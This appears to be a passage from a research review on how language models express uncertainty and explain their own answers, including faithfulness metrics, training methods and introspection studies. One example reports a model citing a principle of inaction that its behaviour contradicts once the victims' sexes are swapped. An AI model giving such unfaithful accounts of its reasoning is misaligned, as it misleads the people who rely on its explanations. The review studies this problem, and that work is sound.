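The five Google and OpenAI models that Yona and colleagues tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with ordinary prompts, because they never hedged. *MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when the prompt didn't mention uncertainty. They ranged from 0.50 to 0.62 when each dataset was scored with whichever of several simple instructions worked best on it.

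The paper's remedy is a longer system prompt written by another language model. The prompt tells the model that it is good at sensing its uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. This raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with prompts that didn't mention uncertainty, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple instruction to express it. The table gives results on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure people and works, using prompts written by GPT-4o.

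| Model | Simple instruction | Hedging examples only | Examples and description of self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The hedging examples alone produced between about half and four fifths of the gain. None of the scores is above 0.75, so the models might have sounded less sure about everything. Human annotators preferred the new responses to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time, but that is evidence only of plausibility, because annotators can't tell from a response how consistent the model's other answers were.

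### When better calibration makes wording less faithful

*MetaFaith* also tested whether methods for improving calibration against facts make a model's wording more faithful. The tests covered four models on four datasets, all with the simple instruction to express uncertainty.

| Calibration method | What it does | Range of cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.51–0.62 |
| Temperature scaling | Changes how evenly the model spreads probability over possible outputs | 0.47–0.69 |
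| Fact-and-Reflection | Prompts the model to list facts and reflect before giving its confidence | 0.17–0.29 |
| SAR | Estimates uncertainty with more weight on the words that matter most to the meaning | 0.10–0.17 |

Temperature scaling raised the score in eight of the 16 combinations and lowered it in five. The other two methods lowered it every time. The paper concludes that calibration methods can harm faithfulness.

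The lowest figures probably exaggerate the harm. SAR estimates uncertainty without rewording anything, so its scores may mostly reflect a different estimate of the model's confidence. Also, if nearly all confidence values fell into one band and empty bands counted as zero, even perfectly matched wording couldn't score much above 0.10. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, warn that the treatment of empty bands can make cMFG unstable.

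Faithfulness and calibration do conflict, though, when a model's consistency differs from its accuracy. Suppose a model gives the same answer in 90% of its samples, is right 70% of the time, and states a confidence of 0.9. Its faithfulness gap is 0 and its calibration gap is 0.2. Correctness training would lower its stated confidence to 0.7, which would eliminate the calibration gap but create a faithfulness gap of 0.2. Consistency training would leave its stated confidence at 0.9, so the model would remain overconfident.

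A model can satisfy both standards only where its consistency matches its accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues measured confidence by sampling answers and comparing their meanings. They found that consistency roughly matched accuracy on open-ended questions for base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Consistency may therefore be a better target before preference training than after it, if preference training makes a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Even a model that is well calibrated on average can still give the same wrong answer to a particular question every time.

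### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, step by step

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which trains models to hedge according to how consistent their own answers are.

1. **Sample answers.** The model answers the question ten times, with no adjustment to favor its likeliest answer. Seven answers name Allen and three name Baker.
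2. **Measure agreement.** A program compares each answer with the other nine. An answer naming Allen agrees with six of them, for a confidence of 0.67. An answer naming Baker agrees with two, for a confidence of 0.22.
3. **Choose a hedge.** A fixed table converts 0.67 to "likely" and 0.22 to "unlikely".
4. **Rewrite.** A second language model works the hedge into the answer: "It is likely that Allen directed the film", or "It is unlikely that Baker directed the film". A cheaper version just adds a sentence such as "It is likely" at the end.
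5. **Fine-tune.** The original model trains on all ten rewritten answers.

The developer keeps all ten answers because FUT is meant to change how the model talks about its answers without changing which answers it gives. The training examples still name Allen 70% of the time, so a model that learns them perfectly will do the same. If the developer kept only the most common answer, training would also teach the model to give that answer more often, and the hedges would soon no longer match how consistently it answers.

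Eikema and colleagues took the conversion table from Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis of how people interpret such words. The last column below shows how often each hedge appeared when the trained OLMo2-13B answered 932 test questions from PopQA.

| Agreement | Hedge | Alternative hedge tested | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.10 | Impossible | Highly improbable | 33.9% |
| 0.10–0.20 | Almost impossible | Improbable | 20.3% |
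| 0.20–0.30 | Unlikely | Doubtful | 3.0% |
| 0.30–0.40 | Somewhat doubtful | Uncertain | 15.9% |
| 0.40–0.55 | Possible | Maybe | 7.2% |
| 0.55–0.70 | Likely | Reasonably possible | 6.4% |
| 0.70–0.80 | Quite likely | Good chance | 3.0% |
| 0.80–0.90 | Very likely | Highly probable | 7.5% |
| 0.90–1 | Certain | Definite | 1.8% |

More than half the time, the model describes its own answer as impossible or almost impossible. "It is impossible that Baker directed the film" is a strange reply to the question of who directed it. A reader would probably take it as a firm denial, when the model is only guessing. A person in the same position would say "I don't know, but maybe Baker". The scoring counts the sentence as faithful because it conveys a low probability.

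### How well the tuning works

The next table gives the results for OLMo2-13B, which trained only on PopQA questions, with the hedges worked into its answers.

| Version | cMFG: PopQA | cMFG: Natural Questions | cMFG: TriviaQA | Accuracy: PopQA | Accuracy: Natural Questions | Accuracy: TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
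| Original, told to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| After FUT | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |

Faithfulness on PopQA rose from 0.52 to 0.78, and nearly all of the gain carried over to the other two question sets. Eikema and colleagues report that, across both ways of adding hedges, FUT lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points compared with the original model under the ordinary prompt. The original model was more accurate when told to express uncertainty, and the FUT version in the table scored 3.0 to 6.6 points below that. The mix of answers hardly changed, differing from the original mix about as much as two sets of samples from the original model differed from each other.

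A constant "possibly" would score about 0.75, so the trained model's 0.78 is weak evidence by itself that its hedges track its consistency. The paper has no shuffled-target control, but its hedge counts allow a rough estimate of one. If the model used the same hedges in random order, with each counted as the midpoint of its band, cMFG would be about 0.63. The actual score is 0.15 higher, so the model does match its hedges to its own consistency to some extent.

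Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that predicts its consistency as a number, and its cMFG on PopQA was even higher, at 0.81. But fewer than 1% of its predictions were above 0.70, and fewer than 1% were below 0.10. By the same estimate, shuffling such middling predictions would still score about 0.70, so assigning them to the right questions adds only 0.11. The numerical version's confidence may therefore be less informative than the other version's, despite its higher score.

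### Where human expectations enter

In FUT, people's expectations fix what "likely" means to readers, and the model's samples decide when to say it.

The conversion table is a convention, and a model can learn a different one. When Eikema and colleagues substituted the alternative hedges, or switched between the two sets at random, cMFG was 0.80. They also changed the scoring instructions to fit the new words, so the result doesn't show that readers would understand both sets equally well. A reader who takes "reasonably possible" to mean 40% would find the phrase too doubtful for an answer with 65% agreement.

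*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes FUT's sentences as repetitive and unnatural. Its method completely separates choosing the confidence level from choosing the words. Reinforcement learning first teaches the model to give each sentence a confidence score that matches its consistency across sampled answers. Another language model then turns the scores into hedges that suit the reader and the occasion, so a developer can change the style without retraining.

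In this method, the model also predicts how faithful its confidence numbers are. When a response is more faithful than average, training gives the faithfulness part of its reward between one and two times the usual weight, depending on how accurate the prediction was. Liu and colleagues report that this improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning.

The reward also includes terms for correctness and for calibration against facts, to limit the conflict between calibration and faithfulness. But on a question of kind B, where a model is 95% consistent and 10% accurate, a faithful confidence would be 0.95 and a calibrated one would be 0.10. If the reward penalized the squared distance from each figure equally, the best stated confidence would be 0.525, which is neither faithful nor calibrated.

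### Hedging words that don't keep their meaning

A model without such training might still use each hedge at a fixed level of consistency, even if readers would interpret it differently. If it said "perhaps" whenever it was 90% consistent, a developer could translate the word for readers. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested whether models use hedges this way, with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedge, the study averaged the model's consistency over the sentences containing it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's consistency elsewhere.

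The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on other datasets. "Perhaps" may therefore mean something different in answers about history than in answers about mathematics.

The hedges also differed little in meaning. For Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation of these averages within a dataset was typically 17% of their mean. If the mean were 0.80, most hedges would fall between about 0.66 and 0.94, although the model's consistency on individual sentences covered nearly the whole scale. The study also measured whether the hedges kept the same order, from least to most confident, across datasets, and it counted the absence of a hedge as one of the hedges. Excluding it lowered the rank correlation from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly changed it for Qwen3-1.7B.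 For several models, then, the reliable distinction is between hedging and not hedging, and the choice of hedge adds little.

A prompt like those in *MetaFaith* made the hedges even more alike in all four models the study tested with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the relative spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. This strengthens the suspicion that prompting helps partly by making the wording more doubtful overall. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that linguistic and internal confidence matched only weakly on individual answers, across 30 models and 10 tasks. It recommends checking a model's wording against held-out data before relying on it.

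### Errors that every sample repeats

Better wording can't help where consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. Each model answered once with a stated confidence, then three more times. All three extra answers agreed with the first in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Consistency training would teach the models to state those six wrong answers with full confidence.

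| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

These models already had better information about their errors than agreement among three samples could provide, so training them to copy that agreement would probably have made their stated confidence less useful. The comparison is somewhat unfair to consistency, because three samples allow only four levels of agreement. The figures are also uncertain because there were so few errors. More samples would give a finer scale but wouldn't expose an error that the model makes every time.

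Stated confidence wasn't fully stable either. When Meyer and colleagues reworded their question about the same answers without changing its meaning, 4% to 9% of the confidence values crossed a threshold of 0.8. Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident by marking right answers wrong. Correcting the key raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%.

### Adding correctness to the target

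CogAlign, a method from Li, He and colleagues (2026) in *From Sampling to Cognition*, tries to handle repeated errors by combining consistency with correctness. The model answers each training question ten times. Let s be the share of right answers, u the share of replies such as "I don't know", and H the spread of the remaining answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The target confidence is

0.25 (1 − u)(1 − H) if s = 0

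s + 0.25 (1 − s) H if s > 0

In the second case, H also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. The idea is that when wrong answers are scattered, none is a strong alternative to a right one, while a single repeated wrong answer reflects a firm false belief.

| Ten sampled answers | Share correct | Target confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer ten times | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ten different wrong answers | 0 | 0 |
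| One right, nine the same wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Seven right, three the same wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Seven right, three different wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Li and colleagues describe this target as closer to the model's internal beliefs than accuracy is. But a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets a target of 0.25, far below its consistency of 1. Getting one of the ten right lowers the target to 0.10. The target mostly measures correctness, with a small adjustment for consistency, and computing it requires an answer key.

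It still worked better than either ingredient alone on the two question sets used for training. The table gives averages over their test questions.

| Training target | Llama-3-8B: calibration error | Llama-3-8B: AUROC | Mistral-7B: calibration error | Mistral-7B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.594 | 0.273 | 0.610 |
| Share correct only | 0.102 | 0.614 | 0.148 | 0.702 |
| Spread of answers only | 0.115 | 0.620 | 0.154 | 0.656 |
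| Combined | 0.075 | 0.642 | 0.078 | 0.727 |

Training on the spread of answers alone is the closest of these to pure consistency training. It cut calibration error by more than half in Llama and by nearly half in Mistral, so consistency is a useful signal on ordinary questions despite its blind spot.

Li and colleagues also compared stated confidence on questions the model always got right with its confidence on questions where its wrong answers were widely scattered. On a ten-point scale, the gap was 3.70 with the combined target, 1.17 with the share correct and 0.72 with the spread of answers. The test left out repeated errors, so it doesn't show how the targets compare on them. It is also unclear why the combined target produced a larger gap than the share correct, since the two are almost identical on these questions. Both are 1 for the first group, and they differ by at most 0.05 for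 the second.

### Reasoning models

Models that reason in writing before they answer raise a further problem, because they can express doubt at many points in a long text. Gani and colleagues tested seven models, most of them reasoning models, on five datasets. To measure consistency, they took the reasoning up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. They also estimated confidence from token probabilities and with a method that uses the model's activations.

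To see what reasoning training changes, they compared two ordinary models with versions trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives results on SuperGPQA, which consists of graduate-level questions, with confidence estimated from activations. The faithfulness score is a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model uses, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures.

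| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The retrained models hesitated and corrected themselves far more, but their internal confidence rose slightly. They had learned to imitate the doubt in another model's text, but not to express doubt where their own confidence was low. A reader would reasonably conclude from the hesitation that the model was struggling. Prompts from *MetaFaith* improved the accuracy of reasoning models but barely changed their faithfulness.

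The three estimates of confidence also differed for the same reasoning. Across whole reasoning texts, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence from token probabilities but only 0.10 with sampled consistency. Gani and colleagues suggest that these models may have no single internal uncertainty for their words to match. A developer who trains a reasoning model on one of these estimates should therefore test it on the others, because wording that matches the token probabilities may still poorly predict whether the model would reason the same way again.

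## Training models to report the reasons for their answers and doubts

When a model gives an answer with 60% confidence, the reader learns that the answer may be wrong, but not why the model is uncertain. The doubt might come from two sources that disagree, an ambiguous question, or a gap in what the model learned. If the model also reported the reason, the reader would know what to check. Researchers can't test such a report against an answer key, so they compare it with the model's behavior.

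### The counterfactual test

Suppose a multiple-choice question ends with "Hint: A", and a model answers A. When asked about the hint, the model says it would have answered B without it. A researcher can delete the hint and ask again. If the model now answers B, the report was accurate, but if it still answers A, the hint made no difference and the report was wrong. This is a counterfactual test, which compares a model's behavior before and after one part of the input is changed.

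The same procedure can produce training data. A program runs the model with and without the hint and compares the two answers. It then writes the result as a sentence, such as "The response would change to B," so nobody has to judge whether the sentence is convincing.

Training a model on explanations written by people is very different from training it on records of its own behavior, which change when the behavior does. A person explaining why A is correct would probably write about the subject of the question, and would write the same thing whether the model had worked out the answer or copied the hint. A model trained on such explanations would learn what good reasons sound like, much as attribution penalties can teach a classifier to highlight the words people would choose.

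Without special training, models often fail to report the influence of a hint. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, questions with hints that changed its answer about half the time. Without such training, the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases.

The test covers only influences that the researcher thought to remove, and the model has to predict the effect of one named cue rather than volunteer its reasons. A model could pass the test for hints and still give a false account of everything else that affected its answer.

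### Explanations that keep up with the model

Records of a model's behavior can go out of date during training, because teaching the model to explain its answers changes its parameters and may also change the answers. Its explanations could then be accurate only for an earlier version of the model.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem. They recorded how Qwen3-8B behaved before training, turned the records into explanations, and trained the model on them without updating them. Their loss has two parts:

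L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

The first part rewards the model for giving the recorded explanation e when asked question q, such as "If the hint were removed, how would the answer change?" The second part penalizes changes in ordinary behavior, measured by how far the model's probabilities for an answer y to input x have moved from the original model's probabilities, p₀. The penalty's strength, λ, was 1 in the main experiments.

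The penalty reduced the change in behavior but didn't eliminate it, so the original and trained models needed different explanations on some test questions. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. If the trained model had only learned to describe the original, it would report that removing the hint changes the answer, when the correct report about itself is that the answer stays the same.

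The trained model usually gave the explanation that matched its current behavior, although all the explanations it was trained on described the original behavior. The table gives the results for questions where the two behaviors required different explanations.

| Task | What the researchers removed | Resolved in favor of current behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | A hint naming one of the options | 79% |
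| Moral judgments of stories from Reddit | An instruction presenting the story as someone else's post | 82% |
| Decisions to refuse or comply with a request | A description of the user's role, such as a teacher | 63% |

Across all the multiple-choice test questions, the explanations matched the trained model's behavior 88% of the time and the original model's 78.5%. Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling and also found it in four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The refusal task was harder because the label depended on another model's judgment of a whole written response. Removing the role also rarely turned compliance into refusal, so the model never learned to predict that outcome.

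Guo and colleagues also tested whether training had just made the model's behavior simpler and easier to describe. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the trained model's behavior and explanations. The copy described the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, well short of the 88% the trained model achieved when describing itself. The trained model also did well both when the hint mattered and when it didn't, which it couldn't have done by always predicting the same thing.

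The researchers then looked inside the model, using activation patching. They paired questions that had the same hint but needed different explanations, because removing the hint would change the answer to only one of them. They copied activations from one question to the other, one layer and one token position at a time, and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation:

effect = (patched score − target's score) / (source's score − target's score)

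The scores are the model's raw preferences for particular outputs. An effect of 0 means the copied activations changed nothing, and 1 means they made the output like that of the question they came from. Across positions, the effects on answers and explanations had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in a model trained without the behavior penalty and 0.20 in the untrained model.

This suggests that the trained model's explanations draw on some of the same computation as its answers. But the 0.89 is only for the answer with the hint, and the explanation must also include what the model would answer without it. For the answer without the hint, patching moved answers and explanations together in one direction but not the other. Guo and colleagues can't explain the asymmetry, though this second test was noisier because the two prompts shared fewer tokens.

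### When the effect disappears

Without the behavior penalty, the explanations instead matched the original model better than the trained one. Guo and colleagues varied several other conditions on the multiple-choice task, including the rank of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A higher rank gives those weights more capacity.

| Condition | Effect absent | Effect present |
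|---|---|---|
| Strength of the behavior penalty, λ | 0 | About 0.005 or more |
| Training explanations that fit current behavior | 60% or fewer | 70% or more |
| LoRA rank | 80 or less | 96 or more |
| Learning rate (the size of each training step) | 0.000005 | 0.00001 or more |

Guo and colleagues hypothesize that the training explanations must stay close enough to the model's current behavior. If most of them are true of the current model, the model can predict them well by using its own computation. The experiment behind the second row supports this. The researchers rewrote the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share fitted the current model and the rest were randomly wrong. When 60% or fewer fitted, the model became bad at explaining both its original and its current behavior.

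Two other results don't fit. At high learning rates, behavior moved far from the original, yet the explanations favored current behavior even more strongly while becoming less accurate overall. With low-rank LoRA, behavior moved less than in full training, but the effect disappeared. The 60–70% threshold shouldn't be treated as a general rule either. It came from an experiment that used five times the usual learning rate, because random errors did little harm at the usual one.

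Training a model on another model's explanations raises the same doubt. Llama-3.1-8B's explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen only on Llama's explanations while keeping its behavior close to the original Qwen's. The trained model still described itself more accurately than it described the original Qwen or Llama, but its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

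The model's explanations also reflected behavior it learned from other training. Guo and colleagues taught Qwen to answer nonsense questions about imaginary science, without training it to explain those answers. It then correctly predicted the effect of a hint on 90.5% of those questions and on 79.8% of new nonsense questions. In four more realistic tests, they added other training data, such as warm and empathetic conversations. This changed how the model responded to hints or decided to refuse, and the explanations tracked those changes. Each model learned only one kind of explanation, in a fixed format, so it isn't known whether the ability would extend to reasons in general.

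None of these models stated its confidence, but outdated records are also a problem in confidence training. In Cacioli's experiment, training changed the model's answers as well as its confidence, so some targets must have become outdated. Penalizing changed answers might help. Either way, developers should compare the finished model's stated confidence with its current answers, not with the record used in training.

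### Whether models explain themselves better than others can

If a model's reports draw on its own computation, the model should have an advantage, which researchers call privileged access, over another model trained on the same records. Li and colleagues tested this by training two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to explain Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often each correctly predicted both whether Qwen3-8B's output would change and what it would become.

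| Change to predict | Qwen, trained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a hint from the question | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Replacing some of Qwen's activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

Qwen was better at explaining Qwen than the other model was on both tasks. The untrained model may have scored very low partly because it misunderstood the required format. Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model to explain the original, which they kept fixed, so "self-explanation" here means that the trained copy explains the model it started from. Guo and colleagues' work more directly tests whether a model can describe itself as it is after training.

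Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that this advantage follows from architecture, because a model already works in its own internal format and an outsider has to translate it. They accept that models may explain themselves better than outsiders can, but deny that this shows a special ability to inspect their own states. They argue this point without running experiments on the models that Li and colleagues trained.

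Another of Li and colleagues' tasks fits the objection well. They inserted a direction from Llama-3.1-8B's activations into an explainer's input, as if it were a word, and asked the explainer what kinds of text activated the direction. A language model scored the explainer's descriptions out of 100 by comparing them with reference descriptions.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
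| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation learned from scratch | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation trained beforehand | 74.1 |

The close relative did as well as the model itself, and the 70B model did almost as well once it had a good translation between the two sets of activations. Here, having a compatible internal format mattered more than being the same model.

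Translation is a less obvious explanation for the hint task, because both explainers read the same text and neither received any activations. Qwen may instead have simulated itself, working out what it would answer without the hint and then reporting the result. Binder and colleagues had raised this possibility for an earlier experiment of their own. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, since an outsider can't run the same computation. But for introspection in the strong sense, they also require the model to represent something about its own internal states, such as "I produced this answer by guessing," which self-simulation doesn't require.

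In their own experiments, they examined other claims of introspection. In one earlier study, models learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict such labels equally well from the input words alone. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell to about that of always choosing the more common label.

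Singh and colleagues also questioned an Anthropic experiment in which models could sometimes tell that researchers had altered their activations to insert a "thought". They added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept, while its activations were left alone. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B correctly identified 40% of the altered activations but attributed another 38% to the prompt. The model may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues think models could probably learn to distinguish altered activations from prompts with training, so their criticism applies to claims about untrained models and doesn't show that training for self-report fails.

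Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between products, such as condos, according to randomly generated preferences. The training examples showed only the choices, not the preferences. When the models later reported how much weight they gave each attribute, their reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Training on examples of accurate self-reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 on kinds of choice which that training didn't cover. Because the preferences were random, the models couldn't have worked them out from common sense. But they may still have been recalling stored facts about their preferences rather than observing a decision as they made it.

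### How much an explanation helps an outsider

Ordinary explanations, which models write without special training, can also be tested against behavior. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model says a patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer, another language model, then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects. The measure is the normalized gain:

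gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 30% of its errors (0.09/0.30), so the gain is 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

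| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But the borrowed explanations, whose writers knew nothing about how the first model had reached its answer, provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from what any capable model might say about the case. Part of it came from correcting the observers' tendency to expect the answer to change too often when they had no explanation. Mayne and colleagues have evidence that the models have some self-knowledge, but a developer who saw only the total gain would greatly overestimate it.

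An average gain can also hide bad explanations. About 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a driverless car continue straight ahead, killing four men and sparing four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

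Singh and colleagues' stricter standard matters for claims about machine minds, but a report can be faithful without meeting it. A model that simulates its answer without the hint, and reports that answer correctly, has given accurate information about the hint's influence. Under the weaker standard, people can learn what would change an answer, which helps them decide whether to trust it, but they learn little about the steps the model took to reach it.

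### Explaining where doubt comes from

Mayne and colleagues also examined cases where a model gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A faithful explanation of such an answer should mention that the model could easily have answered differently, but they found no explanation that did.

Mayne and colleagues also found that models' explanations helped observers more when the models stated higher confidence, even though their answers were no more accurate. Answers given with high, medium and low confidence were right 57%, 58% and 68% of the time respectively, while the explanations raised observers' accuracy by 11.9, 10.2 and 4.5 points. The researchers suggest that confidence may predict how faithful an explanation is even when it doesn't predict whether the answer is right. Another possibility is that models state high confidence in clear-cut cases, where their behavior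 is easier to put into words. The pattern held in the leading commercial models but not consistently in the smaller open ones, and models chose "low" only about 2% of the time.

CLUE, a method that Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, introduced, tries to explain the doubt itself. It gives a language model a claim and two pieces of evidence, and the model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE needs no training and works in three steps:

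1. **Measure the doubt.** A program calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three verdicts. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.90, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely verdicts.
2. **Find the conflicts.** The program uses the model's attention weights to find pairs of phrases, from different texts, that seem important to the verdict. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
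3. **Write the explanation.** The program puts the three most important pairs into the prompt, and the model explains how they affect its certainty. A second version also steers the model's attention towards those phrases as it writes.

If one article reports that a vaccine trial had 300 participants and another reports 3,000, the model's explanation might mention the conflict. A reader could then look up the trial, but wouldn't know to do so from "I'm 60% sure" alone.

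Sun and colleagues tested faithfulness by inserting a random adjective or adverb into the input. They measured how much the entropy changed in either direction, then checked whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. A faithful explanation should mention the words that change the model's uncertainty most. The score is a correlation:

r = [(mean change if mentioned − mean change if not) / standard deviation] × √(m(1 − m))

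Here m is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention. Suppose they mention 20% of the words, and those words change the entropy by 0.12 on average, while the others change it by 0.08. If the standard deviation is 0.10, then r = 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

The table compares CLUE with an ordinary prompt to point out the conflicting or supporting phrases behind the model's doubt. HealthVer contains health claims, and DRUID is closer to everyday fact-checking.

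| Model and dataset | Ordinary prompt | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

With the ordinary prompt, explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that had little effect on the model's uncertainty. CLUE corrected this in all six cases, but faithfulness remained low. Even at 0.102, whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how much that word changed the model's uncertainty.

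A likely weakness of CLUE is that it chooses phrases by their importance to the verdict, and these may not be the phrases that make the model unsure. The model's explanations also often omit the phrases it receives. Even with steering, they covered between 15% and 44% of the pairs in the prompt. The test is also imperfect because it inserts random words, which Mayne and colleagues criticize because they are often irrelevant or make the text unnatural. A sensible explanation need not mention such words.

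### What people thought of the explanations

In a separate study by Sun and colleagues, twelve participants ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the ordinary prompt and one from each version of CLUE. They ranked a CLUE explanation first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. Sun and colleagues describe this as a consistent preference for CLUE.

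However, two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random ranking would put one of them first about 67% of the time. The result for overall quality is almost exactly at chance. The results for helpfulness and for avoiding irrelevant or repeated information (76%) are a little better than chance. Agreement between participants was also moderate to low.

People ranked the version without steering slightly higher for overall quality, although it scored lower on faithfulness. Sun and colleagues think steering makes explanations less natural by tying them more closely to the selected phrases, some of which are fragments. A developer who chose by human preference would therefore have picked the less faithful version.

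CLUE explains only doubt that comes from agreement or conflict in the evidence. It doesn't cover gaps in the model's knowledge or errors the model makes with full confidence.

### Why one measure isn't enough

Other methods explain uncertainty with scores instead of sentences. An uncertainty attribution scores how much each part of an input contributes to a model's uncertainty. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) compared several attribution methods on small networks that rate wine or recognize handwritten digits. The comparison shows how much the choice of test can matter, although these networks aren't language models.

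One way to attribute uncertainty to input features is to have a network make several predictions for the same input, randomly switching off some of its units or connections each time. An ordinary attribution technique then scores each feature's contribution to each prediction, and the variance of a feature's scores is its uncertainty attribution. Suppose a wine's alcohol content gets scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 across three predictions, while its acidity gets 0.3 every time. Alcohol content has an uncertainty attribution of 0.06 and acidity has 0, so the uncertainty appears to come from the alcohol content.

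Schiller and colleagues applied eight metrics. The table shows five of them for three attribution techniques on the wine data, with randomly switched-off units.

| Metric | Better | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attribution after small changes to the input | Lower | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Similarity between repeated runs (cosine) | Higher | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
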